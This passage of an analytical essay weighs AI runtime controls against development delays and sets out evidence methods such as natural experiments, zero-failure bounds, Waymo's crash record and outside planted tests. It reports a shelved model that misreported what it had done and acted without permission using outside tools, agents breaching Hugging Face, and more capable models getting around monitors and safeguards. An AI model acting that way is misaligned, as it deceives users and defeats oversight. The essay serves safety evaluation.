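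OpenAI's motives are harder to judge than its actions. Its policy had committed it to pause development at the critical threshold, which suggests that advance commitments can work. But political pressure was also growing. TechSpot reported that Senator Bernie Sanders had threatened Senate action against AI companies just over a week before the announcement. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an AI safety nonprofit, told Axios that the length and strength of such efforts would depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to verify alignment internally.

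### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The new model could complete harder tasks from start to finish without help. But as Zeff (2026) reported in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said it had regressed in two areas. It was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It also went ahead without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe.

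Runtime controls are meant to catch this second kind of behaviour. OpenAI had announced monitors for Astra-class models that could stop unauthorised activity automatically, so it could have released the model and relied on them. It refused to do so, even though this delayed a more capable product. Its decision is the clearest sign in these months that a developer would not accept runtime control in place of a better-behaved model.

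The decision gives less reason to think that improvements last. Four weeks earlier, OpenAI had called Astra its most aligned model to date, and the next version was worse, so developers can lower R₂ with one model and raise it again with its successor.

OpenAI also chose the standard that the model failed to meet. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, quotes Jain as wanting development to be safe both inside the company and after release. Cancelling a release mainly helps with safety after release, because a developer's own staff train and test a model before any customer can use it. OpenAI said it would concentrate on the safety of future models, which it expects to be even more capable, so the value of the decision depends on whether those models behave better.

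### Amodei's waiting period

In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a different kind of delay, a speed limit on AI that improves AI. It is one of five principles for US legislation outlined in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He fears that a model could eventually build its successor, which would build the next one, without any person understanding the process.

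Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, quotes the proposal, which would require a developer that creates a much more capable model to wait before using it to improve the capabilities of future models. The wait would last perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a qualified government agency could lengthen it substantially.

The proposal restricts a model's autonomy in one area, however good the runtime control is. This implies that control is insufficient for the most consequential work, at least until people have had time to examine the model. Amodei would also require companies to assess the risks of each new model and submit it to outside testing, which they could do during that time.

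Anthropic is experimenting with a shorter version, waiting 14 days after it trains each model that advances the frontier. It also delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic mainly wanted time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, and that no security incident forced the delay. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

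The time gained may be smaller than it sounds. Lifland works for the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development and has modelled these delays. Its median estimates are highly uncertain:

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 day wait for every improved model | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
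| 14-day wait for every improved model | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

The group estimates that the single six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though it suspects the true figure is slightly higher. Research continues while one training run is on hold, so the company can make up most of the lost time. A delay that sets a company back six weeks in a commercial race may therefore give safety researchers much less than six extra weeks.

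Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, defines pacing as developers giving themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety bars, whether by choice or because they have to. That is a better standard than a number of days. Amodei's proposal partly follows it, since the agency could extend the wait. Anthropic's wait is fixed at 14 days, although the company says it will postpone its next training run further if necessary.

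### Does buying time reduce the risk or breed dependence?

Amodei makes the strongest case for buying time in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026). He argues that a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because nobody could have done much with the extra time. The models of that period could not act coherently in the world or deceive people in any significant way, so researchers could not learn from them how to prevent such behaviour in stronger models. Today's models do misbehave in these ways, and researchers can study them. He believes that spending an extra year or two on alignment could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

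Amodei fears that without this work, the next incident will involve agents that are much more capable than those that breached Hugging Face but behave no better. He thinks that in 6 to 12 months, a group of such agents might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

Runtime control fits this argument because researchers need to watch capable models do real work to learn how they fail, and control makes that work less dangerous. In the two-period model, control keeps R₁ low while the research reduces R₂. But Amodei's hopes depend on having a year or two, and the delays that OpenAI and Anthropic have reported lasted weeks.

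The opposing case combines White's argument about levees with the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's objection, raised about OpenAI's long-running model, that a more capable model will find ways around the safeguards. By White's argument, this would be worse than never having had safeguards, because while they work, continuing looks safe and companies build more and more that depends on them. By the time a model can get around the safeguards, the companies have too much invested to stop.

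Events in 2026 support some steps of this argument more than others. Anthropic cited its safeguards as a reason not to pause, and monitoring written reasoning became harder with a new model. OpenAI also expects models to do most of its security work soon, including defence against other models, which would make the controls themselves depend on AI. The evidence for the last step is weaker, because relying on control has not so far made these companies unable to stop. OpenAI stopped training runs and shelved a finished model, and Anthropic delayed its next model only three months after calling a pause unnecessary. However, no company has yet had to give up a widely used product for good.

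Mowshowitz also doubts that the extra time will produce what Amodei hopes for. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei asserts, with little argument, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Lifland thinks reaching very low risk would take many years of slowdown, and calls the companies' plans to speed up safety research with AI nebulous. If they are right, a few months of delay would reduce R₂ only slightly, and even mild dependence could cancel that reduction.

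Some critics think AI development should stop, not just slow down. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares it to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 km/h. He thinks Anthropic's 14-day wait amounts to slowing down to 85, when the driver should stop the car. He supposes, for the sake of argument, that six more generations of models separate today's AI from a dangerous level. Waiting 14 days for each generation would then add only 84 days in total.

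Amodei replies that a halt is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states must not be the first to build powerful AI. The two-period model can represent both views. If a halt reduced R₁ to zero and years of research then cut R₂ to 5%, the total risk would be 5%, lower than in any row of the earlier table. If less careful developers went ahead during the halt and R₂ rose to 15%, the total would be 15%, higher than with no control. Lifland proposes pausing as soon as possible and using the time to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing to China.

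## What evidence would tell the two views apart

In the two-period model, the verdict on runtime control depends on risks that nobody has measured. But the two views also disagree about things that companies can count now:

| Measurement | If control justifies more autonomy | If control makes people careless or defers the harm | Does the result decide anything? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe harm per task | Falls | Falls at first | **No**, both views predict an early fall |
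| Total severe harm | Falls or stays level | Returns to its old level or passes it | Yes |
| Exposure | Grows, but stays below the break-even point | Grows past the break-even point | **Not by itself**, since both views predict growth |
| Planted tests that people catch | Stay level, or rise because people face fewer decisions | Fall month by month | Yes |
| Planted tests that the control catches | Stay level as new models arrive | Fall as new models arrive | Yes |
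| Size of the worst incidents | No larger than before | Larger, though perhaps rarer | Yes, but it may take years |
| Autonomy after a control fails | The company cuts it back until a fix works | The company keeps it, or restores it too early | Yes |
| No disaster in the first few months | Likely | Likely | **No** |

Some of the best-known figures don't help distinguish the two views, because a sceptic of runtime control would expect them too. Serious harm was rarer in flagged auto-mode sessions than in manual ones, and users of auto mode ship more code.

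If total harm rose after agents were given more autonomy under runtime control, that would count against the claim that control keeps the added autonomy from causing more harm. It would not refute the weaker claim that the extra work the agents do is worth the extra harm.

Different evidence would also support each of the sceptics' explanations. If exposure rises sharply while people catch as many planted tests as before, the cause is risk compensation. If exposure stays level but people catch fewer planted tests, the cause is complacency. A control that performs much worse in independent tests than its developer reported suggests false assurance.

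### A study of the change in default

Anthropic changed Claude Code's default permission mode for some customers before others, which makes a natural experiment possible. Anthropic introduced auto mode as an option in March 2026 (*Auto mode for Claude Code*). From 14 August, new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans started in auto mode unless the user had already chosen another default. Enterprise sessions still started in Manual mode (*Choose a permission mode*). According to Anthropic's change log, the remaining plans switched to auto mode by default on 28 September, so the defaults differed for 45 days.

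Team and Enterprise make the best comparison, because both serve organisations. Researchers would take a random sample of all sessions from the two plans, from about two months before 14 August until 27 September. Reviewers who did not know the mode would score any harm, and the researchers would estimate exposure from the number of actions and their stakes. For each measurement, the effect of the new default is:

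**(Team after ÷ Team before) ÷ (Enterprise after ÷ Enterprise before)**

The Enterprise figures stand in for what would have happened to Team customers anyway, for example because models improved. Here is a made-up result for two groups of the same size, assuming that the stakes of each action stay the same:

| | Team before | Team after | Enterprise before | Enterprise after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
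| Actions (millions) | 1.0 | 1.8 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Severe harms per million actions | 20 | 9 | 20 | 18 |
| Total severe harms | 20 | 16.2 | 20 | 21.6 |

In this example, the new default multiplied exposure by 1.8/1.2 = 1.5 and harm per action by 0.45/0.9 = 0.5, so total harm was 25% lower than it would have been without the default. Extra delegation offset half of the safety gain. Looking only at the Team figures would attribute an 80% rise in exposure to the default, even though exposure would have risen 20% without it.

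Complacency needs a separate measurement. Users in both groups review finished code changes, so the researchers could plant harmless faults in the changes that volunteers review and count how many each group catches each month.

#### What could bias it

Enterprise customers may do riskier work or have stricter administrators. Those differences matter only if harm and exposure were already moving differently on the two plans before August, for example because Enterprise customers were expanding their use of agents faster. The researchers can check this.

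Many people also ignored the default. Some Team users kept the mode they had chosen, and some Enterprise administrators had already switched to auto mode. The researchers should therefore compare everyone on one plan with everyone on the other, whichever mode they used. Comparing only people who used auto mode with people who didn't would again mean comparing bold users with cautious ones. The effect on those who switched because of the default is larger than the average across all users. If the default moved 45% of Team users into auto mode and average weekly exposure rose by 90 actions per user, those who switched added about 200 actions each, assuming that nobody else changed their behaviour.

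Other changes happened at around the same time:

- On 7 August, Anthropic stopped charging Pro, Max and Team users for the classifier's share of their usage, which could have increased use of auto mode a week before the default changed.
- On 28 September, Claude Sonnet 5.5 became the default Sonnet model on the day that Enterprise switched, so a simple before-and-after comparison of Enterprise customers would mix the two effects.
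- According to Anthropic's documentation, the classifier's checks moved to the company's servers in different software versions for different plans, so the two groups may not have had quite the same control.

Harm could also be easier to detect in one mode than in the other. If the study relied on flagged sessions from consenting accounts, as Anthropic's own comparison did, a difference in recorded harm could be poor evidence of a difference in actual harm. Flagging may work better in auto mode, or Enterprise customers may share their data less often.

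#### How large it would have to be

The study would need roughly 380 severe harms in each of the table's four columns to have an 80% chance of detecting a one-quarter fall in total harm. If one session in 10,000 ends in severe harm, it would need 3.8 million sessions per column, or about 15 million in all. Detecting a halving of harm per action would take only about 65 severe harms per column, but unlike a fall in total harm, that result would not help tell the two views apart.

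People could not read 15 million sessions, so a model would have to screen them and pass the suspicious ones to human reviewers. The reviewers would also check a random sample of the rest to see what the model had missed.

#### Who has the data

Only Anthropic can link plan, permission mode, classifier decisions and harm across all its customers. Enterprise customers can retrieve transcripts of their own local sessions, according to Anthropic's help pages, but they cannot see other customers' transcripts. Claude Code did not include the plan type in the usage data that customers collect until 3 November, after the comparison had ended.

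Customers have evidence that Anthropic's records lack. A transcript can show that an agent deleted a table, but often only the customer knows whether the table mattered and what it cost to restore. A credible study would therefore need both Anthropic's records and a sample of customers willing to report their losses. Ideally, an outside group would do the analysis.

Forty-five days is too short to show lost skills or a rare disaster. Organisations with Anthropic's settings for US health-privacy law still start in Manual mode, so they could be followed for longer, but they are unusual customers. In October Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its other apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans, with Enterprise to follow after a notice to administrators. If it chose at random which organisations switched first, most of the biases above would disappear.

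### What a record without failures proves

Even a perfect record leaves room for failure. If each trial has a chance p of failing, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still plausible, at the usual 95% level, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

**(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n**

Showing that a failure rate is below one in a million therefore takes three million trials without a failure. If one failure occurs, it takes about 4.7 million trials.

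The weakest assumption is often that the attempts are independent. If the 720 failed prompt-injection attempts in the Trajectory Labs study were all independent, the upper bound on the success rate against auto mode is 3/720, or about 0.4%. But the study ran each of 72 scenarios ten times. If an attack that fails once always fails, the repeats add no information and the bound is about 4%. The right bound is probably between these figures. For example, if the correlation between repeats is 0.5, the 720 attempts are equivalent to about 131 independent ones, and the bound is 2.3%.

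The bound also applies only to attacks of the kind tested. The testers optimised those attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, but a real attacker could adapt to the model in use.

The rule also shows that the perfect score is little evidence that auto mode itself helped. Without auto mode, 0.09% of attempts succeeded, so a control that did nothing would have about a 52% chance of the same score in 720 independent attempts.

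Engineers faced this problem long before AI agents existed. Butler and Finelli (1993) argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that testing cannot establish the very low failure rates that aircraft software needs. By the 3/n rule, showing a rate below one failure in a billion hours requires three billion hours without a failure, or about 34 years of continuous testing on 10,000 computers. Butler and Finelli added that redundant programs do not solve the problem, because nobody can test whether they fail independently at such low rates.

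In *Driving to Safety*, a study for the research institute RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. American drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Showing with 95% confidence that self-driving cars are at least as safe would take 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

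Agents have the advantage of producing trials quickly. Anthropic alone sampled almost a million tool calls for its study of autonomy. But it is hard to know which ones did harm. If reviewers recognise only half of the severe failures, then finding none in n actions gives an upper bound of 6/n on the severe failure rate, instead of 3/n. Reviewers may recognise far fewer than half of the subtle failures.

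The product also changes before a long record can build up. Between 28 September and 9 November, Claude Code gained new default versions of its Sonnet, Haiku and Fable models. On 7 October, Anthropic withdrew a change to the message the agent receives when the classifier blocks it. Under that change, the agent was told that the refusal covered the outcome and not only the exact command. Evidence from before such changes still has some bearing on the current product, but nobody knows how much.

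### Waymo's record

Waymo, the driverless taxi company, has a much longer record than any coding agent. It reports about 271 million miles without a human driver through June 2026 in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It estimates that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over that distance. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) gives the difference as 841 crashes, which implies about 185 actual crashes and 1,026 expected ones.

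The expected number comes from a human benchmark. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) describes the method at an earlier stage, after 56.7 million miles. The researchers calculated human crash rates from police reports and state figures on miles driven, and matched them to the places, road types and vehicle types of Waymo's service. They took Waymo's own crashes from reports it must file with the federal road-safety regulator. Waymo (2026) says its comparison counts crashes regardless of fault.

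Independent evidence supports the same conclusion. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group that insurers fund, found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). That study covered roughly 50 million miles.

Police reports make it possible to estimate how often people crash on a given kind of road, but nobody keeps similar records of how often programmers delete the wrong branch. Without a human benchmark for the work agents do, a company can count an agent's mistakes but can't tell whether a person would have made more.

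#### The withdrawal from freeways

Waymo widened its cars' autonomy in steps. It began freeway rides in November 2025, after years on ordinary streets (Roads & Bridges, *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?*). A year later it offered them in only five of its operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

In April 2026, several Waymo cars failed to recognise freeway construction zones. Waymo paused freeway rides in May, and SFist (2026) quoted the company as expecting to resume them soon with improved software. In June it recalled 3,871 cars. According to the recall notice, quoted in InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis*, a car might enter a construction zone at speed because it gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards or did not recognise the zone.

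The problem came back after Waymo returned to the freeways. Three cars entered an active construction closure near Burlingame, California, and a separate incident involved highway patrol vehicles. On 11 November the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from freeways until it shows it has corrected the problem. The DMV noted that the pattern had persisted despite an earlier restriction and corrective steps, according to Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026). Waymo then stopped freeway rides in its other markets but kept driving on ordinary streets.

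This supports granting autonomy in steps. Because freeways were a separate permission, the DMV and Waymo could withdraw it without shutting down the whole service. A company could likewise take away an agent's access to live databases while still letting it edit files.

The history also fits one of the sceptics' predictions, because Waymo restored the permission before its fix worked. A regulator then took the permission away again. Most companies that use agents have no such regulator, so they would have to set the conditions for restoring autonomy themselves, ideally before anything goes wrong.

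Good performance at one step was weak evidence of how the cars would perform at the next. Waymo said in an earlier edition of its safety data that its human benchmarks covered surface streets, so comparing the cars with those benchmarks could not show how they would handle a closed lane at freeway speed. An agent's record on a test server is similarly limited evidence of how it will perform on a live one.

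#### Why averages hide rare disasters

If a car drives through a construction zone without hitting anyone, that mile is recorded as safe, even if a worker had stood there a minute earlier. The DMV called the incidents an imminent hazard because of what they could have led to, and a crash rate would not have shown that danger.

Severe crashes are also too few for precise estimates. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths, a difference of 55, which implies about three actual crashes against 58 expected from the benchmark. Even if the benchmark is exactly right, a count this small is consistent with a true reduction of anywhere from about 85% to 99%. This is strong evidence that the cars cause fewer serious injuries on average, but it gives almost no information about the risk of an accident that might kill 50 people.

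Failures that affect the whole fleet are even harder to rule out. If a faulty update could make every car misbehave on the same day, each day counts as one trial. After 1,000 days without such a failure, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of 0.3% per day, or about one failure a year, whether the fleet drove one million miles in that time or 271 million. The same reasoning applies when thousands of companies rely on one classifier.

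### Incident databases and mandatory reports

Public collections such as the AI Incident Database rely heavily on news coverage. They show that a type of failure can happen and how it happened, and they are useful for tracking the worst incidents, which are hard to keep secret. But they cannot show whether agents are becoming safer, because nobody knows how much work the agents did or how many failures went unreported. Suppose a database lists ten serious agent incidents one year and 30 the next. If agents did five times as much work in the second year, the rate of incidents per unit of work fell by 40%. If journalists also became twice as likely to report an incident, the rate fell by 70%.

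Mandatory reporting solves part of this problem, as it did for Waymo's crashes. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* describes rules that require more data from driverless-car companies and let the state restrict their permits.

AI developers have narrower reporting duties. California's SB 53, a law on the most capable AI models, requires large developers to report critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control that causes death or injury. These reports could reveal an early disaster, but not how often agents delete customer records or how much work agents did. A more useful duty would also cover serious near misses, the number of actions agents took and the permissions in force, though companies still couldn't report what they hadn't noticed.

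### Insurance claims

Insurers have a reason to measure total losses accurately because they pay for them. Claims data could show whether an agent's rare failures cost more than its everyday ones, and premiums could show whether insurers think a given control reduces losses. But agents have been doing long unattended work for only a short time, so there are few years of claims. Claims data also omit losses that fall below the deductible or that the policy excludes. A flaw in a widely used model could produce thousands of claims at once, which past claims would not predict.

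*Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026) proposes a system that would collect better data. Before an agent acts, software estimates the possible loss compared with a safe alternative, such as recording a proposed deletion without carrying it out. It sets aside money for that loss and allows the action only if enough remains in a fixed budget. An insurer would then have a record of possible losses as well as actual ones.

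Chen tested the idea on databases, refunds and recorded customer-service tasks, not on real insurance claims. The reserve needed to release half of the agent's authority differed 22-fold between settings, which suggests that a single price per action would be badly wrong. In a live test with three models, the system prevented losses at a low budget, but some models proposed actions more persistently after a refusal. Chen treats commitments to outsiders, such as legal filings, as the hardest actions to insure and passes them to a person, so prices would be least informative about actions that nobody can undo.

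### Planted tests by outsiders

Planted tests are the quickest source of evidence to set up, and they measure a miss rate directly because the tester knows which actions are dangerous. An outside group could send new dangerous commands, in the same mix of types, to a control every month and after each model release, and publish the results. It would need about 730 different commands each time to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 89% to 84%. If it also planted commands in the prompts of consenting users, it could see whether people's attention declines over months, which the single sessions of the Claude Code trial could not show.

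Much of the outside testing so far, including the work of Apollo Research and Trajectory Labs, has depended on the developer. Ji and colleagues showed that academics can test a commercial control on their own. An outside group should choose its own cases, keep them secret and publish bad results without the developer's permission.

Even excellent planted tests measure only the miss rate, not how often agents propose harmful actions in real work, how much people delegate or how severe each loss is. A group that combined these tests with session records from a staged change of default would have most of the factors in the formula for expected harm, but would still have to estimate the severity of the rarest losses from very few cases.
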